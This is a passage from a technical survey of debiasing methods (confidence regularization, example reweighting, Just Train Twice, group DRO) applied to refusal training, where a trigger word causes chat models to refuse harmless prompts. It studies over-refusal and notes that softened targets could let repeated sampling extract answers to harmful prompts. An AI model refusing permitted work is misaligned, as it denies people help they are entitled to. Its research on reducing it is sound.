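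Confidence regularization also avoids a weakness of the ensemble, which barely penalizes the main model for giving a 97% probability to answering a harmful prompt. A student that did the same under confidence regularization would get a push of about 0.5 toward refusing, the gap between its refusal probability of 0.03 and the target of 0.53.

The targets come from the teacher's predictions, not the dataset's labels, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher answered a harmless prompt that contains the trigger only 10% of the time, the student's target for answering it would also be about 10%. The method therefore needs a teacher that fits the rare exceptions to the shortcut. Large models usually do, as ordinary BERT did on the rare groups of MultiNLI.

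### Results beside other methods

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times with each method and gave the ensembles the same shortcut-only models. With word overlap as the shortcut, confidence regularization raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% without changing MultiNLI accuracy. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MultiNLI. Learned-mixin kept its MultiNLI accuracy but reached only 64.9% on HANS.

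They also tested hypothesis-only cues in MultiNLI and two other tasks. In FEVER, a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and the symmetric test set removes the cues in the claim's wording. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. QQP's challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs that share most of their words but mostly differ in meaning.

| Training | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, hard | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
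|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.1 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Of the three debiasing methods in the table, confidence regularization did best on the ordinary data for MultiNLI and FEVER, though on MultiNLI it was half a point below ordinary training. Product of experts gained more than confidence regularization on both challenge sets. On FEVER, simply reweighting examples by the cue words in their claims did about as well as confidence regularization, scoring 85.5% on ordinary data and 61.7% on the symmetric set.

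The PAWS columns are the closest parallel to refusals. Duplicates agree with the word-overlap shortcut, as harmful prompts with a trigger agree with the refusal shortcut, and non-duplicates contradict it. Product of experts gained 40 points on non-duplicates and lost 26 on duplicates. Confidence regularization gained 10 and lost 6, a similar ratio of gain to loss. Its advantage on this task was mostly that it changed the model less.

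Utama and colleagues trace the weak result to the training data. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the QQP examples, and $\beta$ is above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Most targets are therefore close to an even split, and the student learns little from them. In the toy dataset, $\beta$ is above 0.9 for 94% of prompts. The method worked best when the training data included examples that contradict the shortcut. With 2,500 PAWS examples added, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on PAWS overall, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same mixture.

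Some of the gain on HANS does not depend on the shortcut. A student trained on the teacher's unscaled probabilities scored 64.4%, a gain of 3.3 points, while the full method gained 8.

Confidence regularization also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MultiNLI, the error was 9.0 with ordinary training, 5.4 with confidence regularization, 7.7 with product of experts and 9.9 with learned-mixin.

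### When nobody knows the shortcut

A follow-up paper by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, gets $\beta$ without a list of cues. Its shortcut-only model is a full-sized copy of the main model, trained briefly on very little data. Sanh and colleagues used a small network instead.

The idea came from an experiment that added a number to 30% of the MultiNLI hypotheses. Each number was a code for a label, and it matched the right label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly every test example where the number matched and wrong on nearly every one where it didn't, so it had learned this cue before anything else.

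For MultiNLI they chose 2,000 examples and three passes, and for the easier QQP task 500 examples and four passes. They looked for a model that classified 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples correctly and made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. High confidence matters because a low-confidence model would assign nearly the same $\beta$ to every example. One pass over 5,000 examples produced a low-confidence model, with most predictions at a probability of around 0.4.

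| Training, with the briefly trained model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 |

The briefly trained version of confidence regularization, which doesn't require knowing the shortcut, scored 1.4 points lower on HANS than the version that used word-overlap features. But it beat ordinary BERT by 0.4 to 3.0 points on each of four other NLI datasets that were not designed around word overlap, while the word-overlap version did worse than BERT on two of them.

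Ten briefly trained models with different random seeds mostly behaved alike. They scored 79% to 85% on examples that word overlap solves and 56% to 59% on the rest. The researchers also saw one run fail to learn anything, which was obvious from its 33% accuracy.

### A target near a coin flip

The targets for the toy dataset show why softening is difficult to use for refusals. A classifier outputs the label with the larger probability, so it would still refuse a plainly harmful prompt with a target of 0.53. A chatbot usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the opening of a response determines whether it is a refusal, a student that matched its targets would comply with 47% of the plainly harmful prompts that contain a trigger. Someone who tried such a prompt three times would get at least one answer about 85% of the time. The student would also refuse 39% of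 the ordinary harmless prompts.

Lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, would do little. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of refusing would rise from 0.53 to 0.54, and even at 0.1 it would be only 0.73.

Models with ordinary safety training already refuse inconsistently when their outputs are sampled. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different outcomes (refusal, partial answer or full answer) in different runs. Prompts with obvious words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and Larsen calls the analysis exploratory. Confidence regularization would make models less certain on the prompts that contain such words.

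A developer could make the refusal decision by taking the most likely option, as a classifier does, and sample only the rest of the response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes its single most likely response. If that response opens like a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples as usual. Across seven models at a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals the models gave when always choosing the most likely token, and the gate kept 98.3%. However, a student trained on softened targets would leave this gate very little margin, since a small error could push a probability of 0.53 below one half.

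Moving the threshold would help with that. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each response with a marker for either refusing or responding, and the developer sets how probable the refusal marker must be before the model refuses. In the toy dataset, any threshold between 0.40 and 0.53 sorts all four groups correctly. Both remedies require control over how the model generates text, which a developer loses after releasing the weights.

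### Flooring the target

Another option is to set a floor under the target for harmful prompts. With a floor of 0.95, a student that matched its targets would comply with at most 5% of the 450 harmful prompts that contain the trigger. But a student that used only the trigger would do best by refusing 93% of the prompts that contain it, so most of the shortcut would return. A floor of 0.80 would lower that refusal rate to 78% but raise the maximum unsafe compliance to 20%. No floor can keep the model safe and also make the trigger useless for predicting refusal, because the method weakens the trigger only by making the model less certain about the harmful prompts.

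The second paper by Utama and colleagues describes a similar method, which makes the targets firmer by gradually moving the shortcut-only model's probabilities toward an even split during training. With product of experts, this recovered 1.2 points on MultiNLI. The strength they chose would raise the toy target only from 0.53 to 0.55. When they moved the probabilities all the way to an even split in a test of example reweighting on question pairs, the PAWS score fell back to that of ordinary training.

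*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) moves the removed probability to an extra dummy class instead of the wrong label. This would keep a refusal model from learning to comply, provided the model could never output the dummy class. It would do less to reduce the model's reliance on the trigger. If 0.47 of the target went to the dummy class for the 450 harmful prompts, a student given only the trigger would still refuse about 96% of the prompts that contain it.

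### Softening borderline prompts only

Restricting confidence regularization to borderline prompts would keep the targets of plainly harmful prompts unchanged, but it would also remove the correction for the shortcut. The shortcut-only model is wrong about harmless prompts with a trigger, so $\beta$ is low and the formula hardly changes their targets. The method would then amount to self-distillation from a teacher that may itself have learned to rely on the trigger.

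Using the model from before refusal training as the teacher avoids that problem. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trains the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. Harmful prompts have ordinary targets, which put all the probability on one token. On harmless prompts, including borderline ones, the loss penalizes the model for departing from the token probabilities it had before refusal training. The original model refused 2% of XSTest's safe prompts, while one version trained only on refusals refused 74%.

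The researchers then added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. On new pairs of this kind, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. They added the prompts and their soft targets together, so the effect of the soft targets alone cannot be determined from this comparison, which also covers only one topic.

*SafeSteer* (2026) offers weaker evidence that a student does not have to copy its teacher's excessive caution. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not over-refuse them. The evidence is weaker because the original model had not over-refused them either, and they were general instructions rather than borderline prompts.

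Softened targets may suit guard models better than chat models, because a guard model outputs a label instead of a conversation. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that current guard models are poorly calibrated. It tested ways to adjust their confidence after training and left changes to the training for later work.

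## Giving more weight to hard examples

Reweighting changes how much each example counts toward the loss but leaves the training targets unchanged. A developer can multiply an example's loss by a weight or repeat the example several times in each pass over the data, which has the same effect on average. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which examples to upweight. Some use a shortcut-only model, while others select examples that a model with access to the full input gets wrong or has difficulty with.

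### Weights from a shortcut-only model

The simplest rule gives each example the weight $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is the shortcut-only model's probability for the right label. Clark and colleagues used this rule as a baseline for their ensembles, and it outscored all of them on HANS. In the toy dataset, the shortcut-only model refuses with probability 450/460 when the trigger is present and 50/540 when it is absent.

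| Group | Prompts | Shortcut-only model, right decision | Weight per prompt | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 450 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 9.8 |
| Harmless, with trigger | 10 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 9.8 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 50 | 0.093 | 0.907 | 45.4 |
| Harmless, without trigger | 490 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 45.4 |

Harmful and harmless prompts now have equal total weight, both with the trigger and without it. This is no accident of the numbers. If $a$ harmful and $b$ harmless prompts contain the trigger, the shortcut-only model refuses with probability $a/(a+b)$, and the two totals are

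$$a \cdot \frac{b}{a+b} \quad\text{and}\quad b \cdot \frac{a}{a+b},$$

which are always equal. A model that could see only the trigger would do best by refusing half of all prompts, whether or not they contained it, so learning the trigger no longer lowers the loss. The target for a harmful prompt is still a definite refusal, though. Unlike confidence regularization, the rule does not teach the model to be unsure about plainly harmful requests.

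With three labels, the rule only weakens the shortcut. In SNLI, 58.4% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions. If the other two labels shared the rest equally, reweighting would reduce the contradictions' share of the weight to about 42%, still above one third. Refusal has two labels, so the rule suits it better than NLI.

The drawback is that the weighting relies heavily on ten harmless prompts with a trigger, each of which counts 45 times as much as a harmful one. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 39 for the 460 prompts with a trigger and about 221 for the whole dataset. XSTest sorts its safe prompts into ten types, so ten training prompts could cover each type only once. If most of the ten were about programming, a model could fit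 them by learning to answer whenever a prompt mentions code.

The rule also gives little weight to most of the examples that teach the model what to refuse. An unusual harmful request that contains a trigger and appears once in the data gets a weight of 0.022, so the model may not learn to refuse it.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, choose the examples without naming a shortcut. They first train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies. Then they train a new model from the start, repeating each example in $E$ several times per pass:

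$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the number of repetitions, and $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training. The first stage must be short because a large network eventually fits its whole training set, leaving no errors to collect. As with the briefly trained models of Utama and colleagues, the method assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the exceptions.

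Suppose the first model has learned exactly the trigger rule. Its errors on the toy dataset are the 50 harmful prompts without a trigger and the ten harmless prompts with one. With $\lambda = 6$, the value Liu and colleagues selected for MultiNLI, a model that could see only the trigger would refuse 88% of the prompts that contain it and 38% of the others. At $\lambda = 21$, harmful prompts make up 68% of the repeated data both with and without the trigger, so the trigger no longer helps to predict harm. But that high share of harmful prompts would make the new model more likely to refuse any prompt. A single factor cannot balance harmful and harmless prompts both with and without the trigger, whereas the weights from a shortcut-only model can.

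### Two models at once, or one model's own confidence

Learning from Failure, which Nam, Cha and colleagues proposed in 2020, also needs no named shortcut, but it trains two models side by side. Liu and colleagues compare their method with it and set out its formulas. The first model, $f_B$, is deliberately biased. Its loss on an example is

$$\frac{1 - f_B(y \mid x)^q}{q},$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this expression equals the gradient of the ordinary loss multiplied by $f_B(y \mid x)^q$, so examples on which the model is already doing well push hardest. With $q = 0.7$, a harmless prompt that the model would answer only 2.2% of the time pushes with about 7% of its usual force. The biased model therefore settles on the easy rule and largely ignores the exceptions.

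The second model, $f_D$, uses the ordinary loss with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{\log f_B(y \mid x)}{\log f_B(y \mid x) + \log f_D(y \mid x)}.$$

Each example's weight is the biased model's share of the two models' combined loss, so it is large when the biased model fails. If the biased model has learned the trigger rule and the second model still gives each label a 50% probability, harmful toy prompts with a trigger get a weight of 0.03 and harmless ones with a trigger get 0.85. The correction depends on the two models staying different, because if the second model also learned the trigger rule, the two losses would match and every weight would be one half, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

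Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, needs only one model. It scales an example's loss by that model's own confidence $p_y$ in the right label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y.$$

The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaces $p_y$ in the weight with the shortcut-only model's probability. The difference is important at the start of training, when the model gives 50% to both decisions on every prompt. Focal loss then weights all prompts equally and does nothing to discourage the model from relying on the trigger. It gives the exceptions more weight only after the model has begun to get them wrong.

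On the toy dataset with $\gamma = 2$, a model given only the trigger as input would minimize focal loss by refusing about 80% of the prompts that contain it and 30% of the others. Under ordinary training the figures are 97.8% and 9.3%. Focal loss makes the model less confident in the shortcut, but using the shortcut still lowers the loss. The ten exceptions also lose their extra weight if the model memorizes them, since its confidence on them is then close to 1.

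### Results on MultiNLI

Liu and colleagues compared these approaches on four datasets, including MultiNLI with negation as the shortcut. They included group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example, and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

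| Training | Group labels for training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| CVaR DRO | no | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | yes | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points, which closed 48% of the 9.8-point gap between ordinary training and group DRO. That was the smallest share it closed on any of the four datasets. The paper reports an average of 75% across them, which matches its table of results, but Liu and colleagues' abstract on the proceedings' website gives 85%. Just Train Twice also had the lowest average accuracy of the five methods on MultiNLI. The comparison with group DRO is slightly uneven, because the group DRO figures for MultiNLI come from Sagawa and colleagues, who made extra adjustments to the loss for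 small groups.

The first model's errors explain the modest gain. On MultiNLI, the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.0% of the training data. The first model misclassified 67.1% of that group, but the group was only 2.2% of all its errors, so nearly all the examples repeated in the second stage were ordinary hard examples. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background is the shortcut, the worst group made up 19.1% of the errors, and its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%.

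*Just Train Twice* includes two further experiments on Waterbirds that suggest what makes a good set of errors. In the first, replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular examples. The second updated the set during training instead of fixing it after the first stage. Updating it every 50 passes did no harm (88.6% worst-group accuracy), but updating it every ten passes lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that CVaR DRO helps so little because it chooses its hard examples anew at every step.

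### Wrong labels and validation data

Repeating the examples a model gets wrong can repeat mislabeled examples along with rare ones. Suppose annotators had mistakenly marked five of the 450 harmful toy prompts with a trigger as harmless and written helpful answers for them. The trigger rule conflicts with all five labels, so the errors would include these prompts as well as the ten real exceptions. One third of the repeated prompts with a trigger would then teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Weighting examples with a shortcut-only model has the same flaw. Labeling mistakes are likely in borderline data, where even the three models that voted on the OR-Bench prompts sometimes let a harmful one through.

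Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled validation examples worked as well as the full set, but half as many lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

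For refusals, this requirement would be easier to meet than labeling a whole training set. A developer could write a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts, with and without triggers, and judge each setting by its performance on the worst of the four groups. XSTest could supply many of the prompts with triggers, but it has no harmless prompts without them, and a developer who tuned on it could no longer use it as a fair test. The developer would also need to know something about the shortcut in advance to choose the triggers.

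### When the weights stop mattering

All of these methods share a weakness when the network is large enough to fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) varied the weights on the training data across several tasks and types of network. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results that they could not distinguish from those of unweighted training.

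Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide a theory of this effect, based on the margin, or how far an example lies on the right side of the decision boundary. A short calculation gives the idea. If $m$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the right label, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large, and a weight $w$ changes it to

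$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

Multiplying an example's loss by 45 is therefore the same as requiring 3.8 more units of log-odds on that example. This is a large increase when the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, where $m$ is about 4.6. But a network that can separate all the examples can keep increasing $m$ on every one of them, and once $m$ reaches 40, the extra 3.8 units hardly affect where the boundary lies.

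BERT reached this state when Sagawa and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, since it fit at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Stopping early avoids the problem, and so can L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that keeps $m$ from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, another method for reducing overfitting, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the size of the effect then depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A developer who gives an example a weight of 45 therefore cannot know how much influence it will have.

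Just Train Twice depends on these safeguards. On Waterbirds, its best L2 penalty was 10,000 times the best one for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues used no penalty and stopped training after at most five passes through the data. Refusal training may also be short enough for example weights to matter, but a model with billions of parameters can quickly memorize a small set of safety examples.

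Subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups, does not have this problem, because a network that fits every example still depends on which examples are in the data, even if it no longer depends on their weights. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), Idrissi and colleagues suggested that discarding examples from the larger classes, or sampling equally from each class, can improve worst-group results with otherwise ordinary training. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone matched group DRO on their toxicity dataset.

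The toy dataset already has 500 prompts of each label, so balancing the labels would change nothing. The developer would need to balance the groups, cutting the 450 harmful prompts with a trigger to ten and the 490 harmless prompts without one to 50. That leaves 120 of the 1,000 prompts. The trigger no longer predicts the label, however long training lasts, but the model has lost 440 examples of requests it should refuse. For a chatbot that must recognize many kinds of harm, this loss could do more harm than the false refusals do.

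*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) keeps more of the data by dividing it in two. One part trains the layers that turn an input into features. The other part, which the network has not seen and so has not memorized, retrains only the final classification layer. Nguyen reports that this method compares favorably with Just Train Twice and group DRO on image and text classification. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no separate layer for deciding whether to refuse.

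### Focal weights in refusal training

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this kind of weighting against false refusals in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*. Their method, Single Token Alignment, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a single artificial token that precedes every prompt. The token is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in their example. Strict filtering removes some training examples, in effect giving them a weight of zero, and a focal mechanism gives more weight to the difficult ones that remain.

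The two kinds of weighting work well together. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, including mislabeled ones, and a strict filter can remove many mislabeled examples beforehand. Training only a single token may also help. One token can hardly memorize a training set, so the example weights should keep more of their effect than if the whole model were trained.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on nine models, including multimodal and reasoning models, and ten datasets, and report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than other methods. That result is for the filter, the focal weights and the token together, so we can't tell from it how much the focal weights contribute. The method also has no shortcut-only model and no groups. The focal mechanism gives more weight to difficult examples, whether they are harmless prompts with a trigger or cleverly disguised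 harmful requests.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) tests a different scheme, overlap-aware loss weighting, alone and together with a second technique. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts with a strong tendency to refuse, and a small correction changed its behavior noticeably. The paper also warns that combining the two techniques can correct too little or push the model in the wrong direction, so the combination needs tuning for each task. Weights that suit one model may therefore be wrong for another, even when both train on the same prompts.

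## Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Reweighting with a shortcut-only model fixes each example's weight before the main model starts training, so nothing corrects a weight that turns out to be too small. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sorts the training examples into groups and changes the groups' weights during training so that the group with the highest loss counts the most.

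### The objective

Earlier researchers had used group DRO to prepare models for changes in label frequencies or data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to shortcuts, with one group for each combination of label and shortcut. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, the method looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

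The group DRO objective depends only on the group with the highest average loss, however few examples it has, whereas ERM gives larger groups more influence.

In the toy dataset, the trigger rule has an average loss of 0.215 but a loss of 3.83 on the ten harmless prompts with a trigger. A coin flip between refusing and answering has a loss of 0.693 on every group. The trigger rule is therefore better under ERM, and the coin flip is better under group DRO. A model that could see only the trigger would do best under group DRO by ignoring the trigger, since refusing prompts with a trigger more than half the time would raise the loss on the harmless ones above 0.693.

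Minimizing the worst group's loss also protects against any change in the mix of groups. If a share $q_g$ of the prompts in actual use comes from group $g$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The two sides are equal when every prompt comes from the worst group, so the loss on the worst possible mixture is exactly what group DRO minimizes.

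For example, suppose half of the prompts sent to a programming assistant are harmless and contain a trigger, 45% are harmless without one, 4% are harmful with one, and 1% are harmful without one. The trigger rule's loss on this mixture would be about 1.98, nine times its loss on the training data. A model with a loss of at most 0.3 on each group would have a loss of at most 0.3 on any mixture of these four groups.

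Other forms of DRO protect against all data distributions within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues chose mixtures of known groups because the broader forms can produce overly pessimistic models by optimizing for implausible distributions.

### The algorithm

Measuring every group's loss on the full dataset before each training step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and repeat four operations:

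1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw an example from it.
2. Raise the group's weight according to the example's loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient, scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

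Suppose the four toy groups start with equal weights of 0.25 and have the current losses in the table below, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 1. The last two columns show the weights after one update, first when the algorithm updates every group's weight at once and then when it has drawn only the third group.

| Group | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight, all groups updated | New weight, only third group drawn |
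|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Harmful, without trigger | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Harmless, with trigger | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Harmless, without trigger | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The third weight rises from 0.25 to 0.76 in the first case and to 0.80 in the second, which follows the published algorithm literally. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches that can contain examples from several groups. A step size of 1 is also large. At 0.01, the third weight would rise only to about 0.254, and the weights would shift gradually over many steps.

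The weights depend on past losses as well as current ones. If all four losses were equal on the next step, the third group would keep its weight of 0.76. An earlier algorithm instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes within 5% of the time of ordinary training per pass through the data. They also prove that it converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which is not the case for neural networks.

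### Networks that fit every training example

Group DRO controls only the loss on the training data. If a network classifies every training example correctly and confidently, its loss is close to zero on every group. It therefore nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst group's loss, even if it does badly on new examples from the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI and ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA until the networks fit the data. They then repeated the experiment with early stopping. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

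| Dataset and training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, full fit | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| CelebA, full fit | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Waterbirds, full fit | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |

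Waterbirds is an exception to the first finding, since group DRO was 17 points ahead there even when both networks fit the training data perfectly. The gain from 6.7% to 86.0% on the same dataset overstates the method's advantage, because the lower figure comes from an ordinary network that had made a single pass through the data and had hardly begun to learn the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%. The gain on MultiNLI is 11 to 12 points in both comparisons.

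Early stopping helps because it keeps the network from fitting every training example, so the network must fit some at the expense of others. A strong L2 penalty has the same effect. On Waterbirds with such a penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO, although average training accuracy was above 97% with both methods. On new images, the worst group's accuracy was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO. Stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so early stopping is probably the more relevant safeguard for language models.

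The algorithm draws each group equally often, which makes small groups easier to memorize. In 1,000 draws from the toy dataset, each of the ten harmless prompts with a trigger would appear about 25 times. Once the model has memorized them, even a weight of 0.76 has almost no effect, so a developer would have to stop training before then.

### An adjustment for small groups

Even with strong regularization, small groups generalize worse than large ones. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 40% of such images, compared with 0.4% of images of landbirds on land. With group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group.

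To compensate, they add a term to each group's loss before looking for the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The developer has to tune the constant $C$. The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and only affects which group counts as the worst. In ERM it would have no effect. With $C = 2$, the term is 0.63 for the ten harmless toy prompts with a trigger and 0.09 for the 490 without one. The smaller group therefore has the higher adjusted loss until its training loss is 0.54 below that of the larger group.

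On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. MultiNLI's smallest group makes up a similar share of its dataset, but it has 1,521 examples, so the adjustment term is only $C/39$.

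### Why fixed weights are not enough

A simpler approach is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with the same tuning as the other methods. On Waterbirds, fixed weights reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, fairly close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI they reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights overemphasized the rarest group and made the model worse on the others. Weights based only on size don't account for some groups being easier to learn than others.

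If the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, there is always a set of fixed weights for which weighted training has the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that this can fail for other losses, using a counterexample with one parameter and two training examples. The best parameter value gives a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a different value, with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

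### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a full training run. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which takes less compute. It starts from a network that has already had ordinary training and retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned the features that determine the right answer and that the last layer merely gives too much weight to the shortcut.

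Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to group DRO in the original experiments. The balanced examples should come from data the network has not trained on, for the same reason that Nguyen splits the training data in two.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists three weaknesses. The group labels may not exist, a small group may not represent the variety of cases it stands for, and several shortcuts quickly split the data into very small groups. For example, tracking five triggers separately, together with the harmful or harmless label, would divide the toy dataset into 64 groups with an average of 16 prompts each. Since every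 group in the balanced set must be the same size, the smallest group limits the size of all the others.

Like Nguyen's method, last-layer retraining is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a classifier. A chatbot's last layer produces the scores for every word it can write, so retraining that layer on a small set of refusals and answers could change the chatbot's writing in general.

### With very few examples

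Delzer and Bender tested both methods on image data with very few exceptions to the shortcut. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The toy dataset is similar, with ten harmless prompts that contain a trigger. They applied the corrections to networks that had already learned the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on test images, using correct group labels. In the first four rows, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the training images.

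| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
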